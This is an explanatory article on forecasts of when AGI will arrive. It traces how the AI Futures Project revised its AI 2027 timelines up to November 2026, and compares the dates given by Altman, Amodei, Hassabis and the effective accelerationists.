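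AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* puts the effect of this bug at nine months. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the team's own moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. They also lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

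The team kept the superexponential curve and said that it should have given it more than 45% probability. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, because the horizon measures how long the tasks take people. The trend has to bend upwards for AI to get there with a finite amount of computation. titotal had found infinite horizons absurd, since a person with unlimited time could accomplish almost anything. Much of this dispute is about whether a horizon measures tasks that people can do or difficulty in itself, and on METR's definition the team has the stronger argument. But that argument shows only that the curve must bend eventually, not that the bend had begun by 2025 or that each doubling takes 10% less time. The early dates needed something like both to be true.

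They also disagreed about whether anyone should use such a model. titotal had seen people basing life decisions on AI 2027 and thought it lacked the conceptual or empirical support for that. Lifland replied that people can't avoid the question, because someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on when AGI will come even if she doesn't put a number on it. He argued that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. This is a fair defence of modelling, but the correction also shows that people could not rely much on the headline date, which moved by more than two years within months.

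### Later dates, for different reasons

Both forecasters moved their dates for AGI, by which they still meant TED-AI, later during 2025.

| When stated | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Lifland, Automated Coder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | | |
| July 2025 | | 2033 | | |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | | | |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 | | |
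| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | | | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo seems to have moved his dates later mainly because AI progress in 2025 was slower than he had expected. In August he endorsed the direction of *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, a post by the AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025). Greenblatt had thought companies might greatly scale up reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and reach eight-hour time horizons by then. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, with no very large jumps. That was faster than the 185 days in 2024, but Kokotajlo had been expecting something closer to an explosion. In November he wrote that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario".

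Lifland moved his dates later mainly because of modelling. He attributed a two-year move in July to corrections to the old model and to "downlift", evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He moved them another two years because of early results from the AI Futures Model, which the team published at the end of December. This model first estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, based on the time horizon it would have. It then simulates how quickly companies will reach that amount as AI takes over more of the research.

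The AI Futures Model can't account for much of Kokotajlo's shift. His median moved about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026, if a forecast that gives only a year is counted as the middle of that year. A year and a half of that shift had happened by August, four months before the model came out, though he may have learned something from the corrections to the previous model. The model accounts for most of Lifland's shift of about three and a half years, and the only new fact about the world he named was downlift, the finding that AI tools slowed developers down.

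### What the newspapers got wrong

In January 2026 several newspapers reported the new model as a retreat from earlier dates. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, for example, reports that the date for autonomous coding moved from 2027 to the "early 2030s", and gives 2034 for superintelligence. The Guardian ran a story with nearly the same headline.

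Besides confusing mode and median, this comparison confuses Lifland's forecast with Kokotajlo's. The model's website showed results for Lifland's settings by default until after the articles came out, as stated at the top of the page. The AI Futures Project complained that reporters had taken these results for Kokotajlo's view. Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was early 2032, which fits "early 2030s", but Kokotajlo's was late 2029. Readers thus got the impression that Kokotajlo had moved his coding date by four years or more, when he had moved his AGI date by two and a half. The articles in The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror also implied that the team had once been confident of 2027.

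The Irish Examiner article includes details that correct its own account. It reports that 2027 was only a "most likely" guess and quotes Kokotajlo's remark that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication.

Critics thought the project had brought this on itself. When members of the team said they had seen the scenario as the point of AI 2027 and the timelines as secondary, a reader replied that a focus on the timeline was entirely predictable, given how central it was to the presentation. The criticism is fair, since the project had put a year in its title, and one of the authors conceded that the footnote about medians didn't give Kokotajlo's median of 2028. In January the project admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It then made Kokotajlo's settings the default and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of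 AI 2027.

The date in AI 2027 may be earlier than even the mode. AI 2027 built its story by repeatedly choosing the most likely next step, and another reader noted that this method gives a date earlier than the most likely one overall. If a story has five stages, each most likely to take four months but averaging eight because some drag on, adding up the most likely lengths gives 20 months. But with a typical skewed distribution (a gamma distribution with those values), the most likely total is 36 months, because at least one stage will probably drag on.

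### The dates come back

The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again on 2 April 2026. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their median dates for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier in three months.

Most of the stated reasons for the earlier dates were measurements. A new version of METR's time-horizon tests showed a faster trend, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had kept to that trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut his to four and a half. They also noted that programmers had adopted coding agents very quickly.

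One change was a judgement by Kokotajlo, who was so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, which on a steady trend would take six months at his new doubling time and nearly nine at his old one. The cut could therefore account for between a third and a half of his year-and-a-half move. It may have been a good judgement, but a disappointing model could easily lead him to raise the requirement again.

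*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the next update, moved Kokotajlo's median to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030. Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time, gave January 2029. The three described the change as slight, but they also clarified that from August their forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company slowing it down. Their earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, though some of the forecasters had been assuming there would be none. The new condition could therefore explain some of the difference between the April and August dates.

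The three forecasters disagree mostly about how long AI could take if progress is slow. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027, and Lifland gave the same chance by June 2027, five months later. Their medians are 26 months apart, and their 90% dates, April 2030 and October 2070, are four decades apart. A reader remarked that their dates were not getting closer, and Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

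### The August model by hand

The team had become unhappy with time horizons because nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It was also still unclear whether the curve was superexponential. In August they added two other ways of setting the target, company revenue and coding uplift, and gave most weight to uplift.

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI tools speed up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the team extrapolates the excess over 1. If the excess doubles every D months, the wait for an Automated Coder is

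D × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)).

Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a current uplift of 2, a target uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months for the uplift's excess over 1. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028.

| Uplift now | Doubling time of the excess | Target uplift | Wait | Automated Coder arrives |
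| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 32 | 17 months | January 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | April 2030 |

The target affects the forecast date least. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds only three and a half months, whereas a threefold change in the required time horizon shifted the date by six to nine months under the old method. This is an advantage of the new method, because the target is the number that nobody can observe yet.

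The present uplift matters much more and is surprisingly uncertain. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. Moving from the lowest of these estimates to the highest changes the predicted arrival date by more than two and a half years.

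The doubling time also comes largely from Anthropic's surveys. Employees reported an uplift of 1.25 and, seven months later, 4. The excess over 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The team lengthened this to three and a half months because Mythos Preview, an unusually strong Anthropic model, was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo raised his to five in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. The team admits that employees of an AI company probably exaggerate how much its AI helps them, but argues that this affects the growth rate only if the exaggeration is growing. That is plausible, but employees' enthusiasm could easily have grown over those seven months, when coding agents took off.

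Kokotajlo's median was half a year earlier than this simple calculation gives. In the full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI automates more of the coding, and AI also speeds up the research that improves it. He was also struck that the time-horizon, revenue and uplift methods gave much the same date. And if events continued at about 75% of the pace in AI 2027, as he judged they had so far, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. This agreement deserves some weight, but less than four independent estimates would, because the first three methods all feed into the same simulation of how quickly effective compute grows, and the same person chose the inputs to each. The authors said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but that their existing views could still have biased them.

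### November 2026

The August forecasts lasted less than three months. On 5 November METR reported on four of its researchers' 11 weeks at Anthropic. The researchers estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Five days later Lifland and colleagues calculated that these estimates implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

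In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% in Kokotajlo's model forecast, the most aggressive of the team's. The forecast was for overall progress, which is harder to speed up than individual employees' work because experiments also need computing power. In 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic had guessed that a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%.

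This is why all the authors came to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as saying he was "scared, sad, and angry" that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all.

The team used several methods. If progress continued at its recent rate, AI would reach the research judgement of a SAR by July or September 2027. Extrapolating employees' reports of uplift gave mid-2028, and extrapolating Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI does gave late 2027. The earliest date, February 2027, came from running the AI Futures Model and keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's speed-up. This last result is the least reliable, because the model had given what happened less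 than a 4% chance and so may be wrong, while the filtering assumes that it is right. The team suspected that the model was wrong but couldn't establish why. Also requiring the futures to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gave a later date.

Few people outside Anthropic can check the evidence, because the company redacted the most important parts of METR's report. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called the data proprietary and accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

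People who accepted METR's findings drew different conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, where AI builds better AI), Zvi found the result unsurprising and thought that anyone substantially revising their views should have done so months earlier. In his later post, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the expected outcome.

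Karthik Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, objects in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* to the step from a SAR to TED-AI. METR measured how far AI speeds up AI research, but people who expect AGI late often accept that AI research can be automated. They doubt that an automated researcher could quickly master other fields, where companies may have to collect data slowly from the outside world. METR's report has no evidence on this, so the team's 35–65% probability of TED-AI before 2028 depends on an assumption the team made before the report came out. Tadepalli's case against the SAR forecast itself is much weaker. He points out that more computing power for experiments, rather than help from AI, may explain some of Anthropic's acceleration, in which case the feedback loop is weaker than the team thinks.

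Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, challenges the measurements that the team has used since 2025. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than in METR's tests, whose tasks have to be tidy enough for a machine to mark. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. This is good evidence against using benchmark time horizons to describe what AI can do as an employee. It is weaker evidence about whether research is speeding up, because many short tasks done quickly can still save a lot of time. Naam also used little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration and which had released less detail than OpenAI.

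## What dates have Altman, Amodei and Hassabis given?

Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis have given their dates in essays, interviews and talks. Unlike Kokotajlo and Lifland, they don't publish probability distributions over years, so readers mostly have to infer dates from their wording. In 2026 all three pointed to years before 2030, but for different milestones. Altman's date was for a system he would call AGI, Amodei's for powerful AI, and Hassabis's for a machine with every human cognitive ability.

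### Altman's timetable

In March 2021, nine months after GPT-3 came out, Altman published the essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. It predicted that programs that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years (by March 2026), and would work on assembly lines and perhaps become companions within a decade (by March 2031). "In the decades after that", they would do almost everything, including making scientific discoveries. This last stage, the one that sounds like AGI, has no deadline. Karpf, in *Let's tap the brakes on this AI hype*, called the essay a manifesto and doubted that anyone had properly tested its claims.

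| When | What Altman or OpenAI said | Milestone | Years implied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2021 | "In the decades after that" | AI does almost everything, including new science | After March 2031 |
| May 2023 | "Conceivable" within ten years | AI exceeds expert skill in most domains | Possibly by May 2033 |
| September 2024 | "Possible" in "a few thousand days" | Superintelligence | Possibly from March 2030 |
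| January 2025 | "We know how to build AGI" | AGI | None |
| October 2025 | A goal of March 2028 | Automated AI researcher | By March 2028 |
| August 2026 | By the end of the year | An internal system that Altman would call AGI | By December 2026 |

In a May 2023 OpenAI post on how to govern superintelligence, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. beecom.pages.dev's *Openai Ceo Sam Altman Says Superintelligence Is A Few Thousand Days Away* quotes the sentence. The milestone is demanding, but "conceivable" is a weak word, and someone who put the chance at 5% could honestly have signed the statement.

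Altman was a little bolder on 23 September 2024, when he wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". He added that it might take longer but said he was confident of getting there. Morris (2024) reported this in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* as a claim that AI could outsmart people sooner than many expect.

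The two statements don't show whether Altman's date moved earlier or later. If "a few thousand days" means 3,000, the period ends in December 2032, five months before the end of OpenAI's ten years. On a looser reading of "a few", it runs to 2038, several years after them. Neither statement includes a probability, so there are no medians to compare.

Altman's tone changed more over the following winter than his dates did. In November 2024 he told Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, that OpenAI basically knew what to do to reach AGI. In December OpenAI announced results from o3, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, and they were much better than those of the model it had released in the autumn. In January 2025 Altman wrote that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI". In February, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says AI is progressing faster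 than Moore’s law*, he wrote that AGI was "coming into view". These are claims about method and direction, and a company that knows how to build something can still need an unknown number of years and chips to do it.

OpenAI's most precise date is a goal Altman announced in October 2025, to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said in a post called *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built the intern. It defines the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities, so it is some way short of an AI that can choose what to work on, the part of research that many forecasters expect to be hardest. Still, few statements by lab leaders give a deadline and describe what should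 happen, and are then followed by a report from the company in the month it had named.

### What Altman would call AGI

Altman gave his boldest date in August 2026. Heath's TIME article *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026) reports his view that OpenAI was "not quite yet" at AGI but by the end of the year would have an internal system that he would call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, estimated that OpenAI was 80% of the way there. As Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) points out, no scale exists for measuring this, so the 80% is an impression.

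Altman's reason was that he expected Astra, the family of models OpenAI was about to release, to be the company's first that could invent new things in a way that mattered. He thinks this ability is especially close to AGI. In 2021 he had put scientific discovery in the last stage of his timetable, after 2031, so his date for it had moved at least four years earlier.

He may also have lowered his standard for AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". techtrenches.dev's *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) describes what happened to that definition. A 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to systems that could earn at least $100 billion in profit. In August 2025 Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their deal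 so that OpenAI's payments no longer depended on reaching AGI. On 3 September, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman, now OpenAI's president, welcomed his audience to "the AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there".

The charter's wording never changed, but OpenAI didn't show that Astra met it. The company published Astra's scores in mathematics, puzzles and hacking. According to techtrenches.dev, it left out GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, which comes closest to what the charter describes. The omission doesn't prove that Astra scored badly, and even a good score wouldn't have settled the matter, because GDPval sets short tasks and the charter is about work. But there is very little evidence for checking Brockman's claim against OpenAI's own definition. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI παρουσιάζει το Astra ως αφετηρία της εποχής AGI* (2026) reports that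 Brockman was cautious at one point, saying that people might look back on Astra as the model that created AGI. It also notes that Altman had called AGI at best a poorly defined marketing term.

OpenAI's goals suggest that Altman's AGI is weaker than AGI in the general sense. OpenAI would have AGI in December 2026 but doesn't expect an automated AI researcher until March 2028. An AI that did most or all cognitive work as well as people could presumably do AI research too. A system could meet the charter's definition and still be a mediocre scientist, because most economically valuable work isn't research. But Altman says he thinks AGI is close because Astra can invent things, and an AI that invents things well should be good at research. He most likely uses "AGI" to mean an impressive system that still needs a lot of supervision.

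Altman's other statements are as hard to interpret. On 27 July 2026, a month before the TIME article, ABC News ran the headline *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The singularity usually means the point when technology improves itself too quickly for people to follow or predict. Most people who use the word would expect AGI to come first, but Altman announced the singularity before he announced AGI. At Davos in January 2026, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz told Hassabis that Altman wished everyone could agree that AI had "whooshed by" AGI and was moving on to superintelligence. Hassabis replied that he was sure Altman did wish that, and that nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term.

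In the last weeks of 2026 Altman talked less about when superintelligence would come and more about restraining it. On 30 November he wrote that society needed limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence could get, and that it would "soon" have to decide what those limits should be. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he expected near-term progress to depend on how well developers could monitor and align their models. OpenAI proposed to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and to publish its own progress on it. People can measure perplexity, unlike AGI as Altman uses the word, but it is far from a measure of what a model can do at work.

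Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* quotes Altman as saying it would be "very bad" if the world and the companies treated the next four years as they had treated the last four. Those four years end in late 2030, within his "few thousand days", but he was giving a warning, which hardly counts as another predicted date.

On 1 December, Altman told an audience at an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing that humanity knows of in the universe. The deadline for his August claim about AGI was then 30 days away. Rediff's *Sam Altman Predicts AI Will Fuel* (2026) reports his forecast that expectations of AI will have "totally changed" by the end of 2027. That forecast has a deadline, but almost anything could count as meeting it.

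### Amodei and powerful AI

Amodei's dates are easier to follow because he explained what he was dating. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he avoided the term AGI and defined "powerful AI" instead. Such a system would outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and it could use a computer in every way a remote worker can and work on its own for days or weeks. It would run as millions of copies, each thinking roughly ten to a hundred times as fast as a person, which he summed up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

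The copies affect the date because powerful AI requires a great deal of hardware as well as a clever model. Amodei noted that the data centres companies were planning for about 2027 would be large enough. In January 2025 he wrote that making the AI he had in mind would take "millions of chips" and at least tens of billions of dollars. His date was partly a forecast about construction, which outsiders can check more easily than a forecast about intelligence.

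| When | What Amodei said | Milestone | Years implied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2023 | "Two or three years" | AI that seems like a generally well-educated human in conversation | August 2025 to August 2026 |
| October 2024 | "As early as 2026" | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest |
| January 2025 | Two to three years | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | January 2027 to January 2028 |
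| January 2025 | Most likely 2026–2027 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 |
| February 2025 | 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030 | A country of geniuses in a datacenter | By the end of 2030 |
| January 2026 | Perhaps only one or two years, and "much less than 5 years" | Powerful AI | Perhaps 2027, and well before 2031 |

Amodei's confidence varied more than his dates did. In October 2024 he added that powerful AI might take much longer than 2026. By late January 2025 he thought it "most likely" to come in 2026 or 2027. In February, in a statement after the Paris AI summit, he called those years only possible, but for the first time he also gave a limit, 2030. That limit is the most useful of his predictions because, if 2030 ends without powerful AI, he will have been wrong about something he called almost certain. None of the phrases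 Altman used about superintelligence commits him to a date as firmly.

In its March 2025 advice to the White House on AI policy, Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The company took the early part of its chief executive's range as its forecast and dropped his qualifications.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (26 January 2026), an essay mostly about danger, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be only one or two years away, though it might also be considerably further off. He suspected that AI able to do most or all jobs would exist in much less than five years, but that it might take one to five years to spread through white-collar work. People who quote him on jobs often confuse these two timelines, one for what AI can do and the other for its effect on the economy. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’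 humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings, while Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) led with the risk of damage to civilisation.

In June he described the progress behind these dates in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that in four years AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, called for the slowdown, which he hoped would give the world another year or two to prepare. If it worked, his window of January 2027 to January 2028 would move by about that much, to between January 2028 and January 2030, which is still within his own limit. But the essay makes his record harder to judge. If 2027 passes without powerful AI, he could fairly attribute some of the delay to a slowdown he asked for, and nobody will know exactly how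 much.

### Is it always two to three years away?

A common complaint about Amodei is that he always says AGI is two or three years away. In August 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI might be two or three years from seeming like a generally well-educated human. According to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he said at Davos in January 2025 that AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks was two to three years away. His predicted window had moved 17 months later in the 17 months between the two statements, a drift of +1.

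Amodei's 2023 and 2025 predictions were about different milestones, so the later date was not a postponement. The 2023 milestone is about how a model comes across to someone who talks to it for an hour or so. A model could pass that test and still be unable to finish a week's work or find its own mistakes. The 2025 milestone is much harder because it requires a model to beat nearly everyone at nearly everything, and he expects it about a year and a half after the first.

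From October 2024, Amodei described roughly the same milestone each time, so those dates can be compared. In January 2025 he gave "2026 or 2027", which has its midpoint at the start of 2027. In January 2026 he said "one or two years", which has its midpoint in July 2027. His date therefore slipped by half a year in one year, a drift of +0.5. But at Davos, also in January 2025, he said two to three years, which has its midpoint in July 2027 as well. Measured from that statement, the drift is zero. In either case, the time he expected until AGI got shorter, from two or three years to one or two.

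Critics can still argue that Amodei's earliest date has slipped. In October 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and by January 2026 he was saying it could be only one or two years away, which means 2027 at the earliest. His 2024 wording leaves the size of the slip unclear. It was about a year if he meant early 2026, but almost nothing if he meant December.

The reply also leaves open whether he would have given a good date for the harder milestone in 2023. He has used "two to three years" for other things too. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that, on a straightforward extrapolation, AI might in two to three years help many more people carry out large biological attacks. Plausibly, two or three years is about as far ahead as he can see. A lab knows roughly how large its next models will be and roughly how much extra size has improved past models, and beyond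 that it is guessing. If so, he means that the milestone lies within the range of models he can picture, and listeners shouldn't read a precise year into the phrase.

### Hassabis moves later, then much earlier

Hassabis has the reputation of being the cautious one. His dates have nevertheless moved more than Amodei's, and in both directions.

| When | What Hassabis said | Years implied |
| --- | --- | --- |
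| Autumn 2024 | As soon as ten years | About 2034 |
| January 2025 | "Probably three to five years away" | January 2028 to January 2030 |
| March 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| June 2025 | Perhaps a 50% chance within five to ten years | A median between 2030 and 2035 |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | "5 to 10 years away" | 2031 to 2036 |
| May 2026 | "2030 plus or minus a year" | 2029 to 2031 |
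| October 2026 | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 |

Hassabis has kept the same definition of AGI throughout. In an interview published by Kantrowitz (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, he described it as a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities that humans can. A year later at Davos he stressed the word "all". He said an AGI would have to come up with a theory like general relativity, not just prove a known conjecture, and invent a new kind of art as Picasso did. It would also need physical intelligence, and he thought robotics was still far behind. An AI that did most jobs better than most people would not meet this definition, which is much stricter than Altman's and probably stricter than Amodei's.

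Hassabis's dates under this definition went from about 2034 in autumn 2024 to 2028–2030 in January 2025, and back to 2030–2035 in March. The middle of the range moved more than three and a half years later between January and March. Kokotajlo moved his median only one year later that winter, so it is hard to believe that anything in AI justified so large a change. More likely Hassabis had a very wide range in mind and quoted different parts of it to different people.

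From March 2025 to January 2026 Hassabis kept to five to ten years, which gave him a drift of +1. The complaint about Amodei fits Hassabis better in these months, because he was dating the same milestone each time. In his defence, he might have pointed to the 20-year mission he had in mind when he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, which he said in a June 2025 interview was almost exactly on track. But 20 years from 2010 is 2030, the start of his range, so he was still allowing for up to five years of delay. Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü* reports that he put the chance of AGI in the next five to ten years at perhaps 50%. That estimate deserves more weight than a bare range, because in giving it he acknowledged that AGI may well come later.

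Hassabis's predicted dates then moved earlier quickly. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) compares his January remarks with a talk at Stanford about four months later, in which he gave "2030 plus or minus a year". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that language models will lead to AGI, agreed with Hassabis's definition and his January remarks, and expects no AGI this decade. Hassabis's two statements are less contradictory than the title suggests, since the ranges meet at 2031 and someone whose honest range was 2029 to 2036 could have made either. But by October he was telling The Wall Street Journal's magazine that AGI was two to three years away, which doesn't overlap with his January range, and that he was "updating nearer and nearer". Between January and October the middle of his range moved from mid-2033 to spring 2029, a drift of nearly −6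 years per year.

Reports differ on how his estimate changed in between. The magazine's profile gave his earlier estimate as three to five years, while Free Press Journal reports that other outlets had quoted longer ranges from Davos and from a summit in India in February. These accounts may not conflict, since three to five years from May 2026 is 2029 to 2031, the same as 2030 plus or minus one. They conflict only if the three-to-five-year estimate dates from the start of the year, when he was still saying five to ten.

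Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) partly attributes Hassabis's earlier date to agents, systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. After Google's developer conference in May, he called them, in effect, a practice run for AGI. His list of what is missing gives much less reason for an earlier date, because it has changed little. In January 2025 he named reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency and the ability to invent hypotheses. In April 2026 he again named memory, reasoning and consistency, and added continual learning (a model's ability to keep learning from new experience).

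An earlier date is compatible with a short list of gaps that hasn't shrunk if each gap is getting narrower, as the one in reasoning clearly was. But Hassabis hasn't explained how much the others have narrowed, or which he expects to close last. In 2025 he thought AGI still needed a big breakthrough, though he believed one was on the way. It would help to know whether he now thinks it has happened.

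Hassabis would test for AGI by training a system on only what people knew at some date early in the twentieth century and seeing whether it could do what Einstein did next. Free Press Journal gives the cut-off as 1911 and the target as general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) gives 1901 and the discoveries of 1905. Either version would be hard to run because far less text survives from before those dates than labs now use for training. The test is still more definite than any standard Altman has offered, and a system that passed it would convince a lot of people.

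Exame also reports that in August 2026 Hassabis became chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and chair of DeepMind, and stopped running the lab day to day. He can still see unreleased models but has less control than before over how fast the lab moves, so his October date is a little closer to an observer's forecast than his earlier ones were.

But according to Tom's Guide, he acknowledged that he intended some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. He didn't say which remarks he meant. Someone with that aim would naturally quote the early end of his range in public, so his 2026 dates may be earlier than the ones he believes.

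He may have wanted people to feel more urgency in the autumn than in the spring, but otherwise the admission doesn't explain why the date kept moving between May and October. According to a report cited by Free Press Journal, he told a summit in Dublin about a week before the newspaper's article that the industry was heading for a serious security incident within roughly two years unless governments and companies raised their safety standards.

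## Do effective accelerationists give dates for AGI?

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) grew out of an argument about whether technology should advance faster, which does not require predicting when AGI will arrive. Guillaume Verdon launched the movement under the name Beff Jezos in a May 2022 tweet, quoted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Verdon had seen pessimism about technology spreading online since late 2021 and thought it dangerous, because he believes that expecting a bad future makes one more likely.

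### An argument with no clock in it

Two months later, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), the latter Verdon's still-anonymous co-founder, set out the reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture and burn more of it. On their reading, the universe strongly favours futures with more life, because living things use up energy much faster than rocks do. They treat evolution, intelligence and capitalism as later products of the same tendency. In their view, markets find resources and put them to use much as brains do, so governments should leave markets free to experiment. They conclude that people should help the process along.

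This argument ranks futures by how likely they are and how much energy they use. Someone who accepts it would advise building faster whether AGI were two years away or fifty. Kokotajlo needs a date because he worries about whether people will be ready in time, but Verdon has no such deadline.

The movement's measure of progress also makes a few years look unimportant. Its members want to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use. The first level equals all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and people now use roughly 1/9,000 of that. If energy use grew by 2% a year, reaching that level would take about 460 years.

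The *Notes* use "AGI" only twice, both times to describe opponents. Their equivalent of an end point is an "asymptotic limit", or technocapital singularity, and a curve approaches an asymptote without ever reaching it. Another early post, "What the F* is e/acc?", lists AGI as one of the movement's four goals, alongside more energy, a growing population and economy, and travel between the stars. It calls AGI the greatest "force multiplier" in history but gives no year for it in the passage that lists the goals.

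One reader answered the *Notes* with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back. The story is a good objection to the argument's last step, since a physical tendency can be real without being worth helping. The argument also leaves the timing open, because a tendency towards more intelligence over billions of years does not help predict whether machines will match people this decade.

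### What Verdon told Fridman

In December 2023, shortly after Forbes revealed that Verdon was Beff Jezos, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how far away the singularity was. Verdon replied that he didn't know if he believed in a "finite time singularity", according to the podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He expected growth to approach an asymptote because the speed of light and other physical limits restrict how fast a civilisation can expand.

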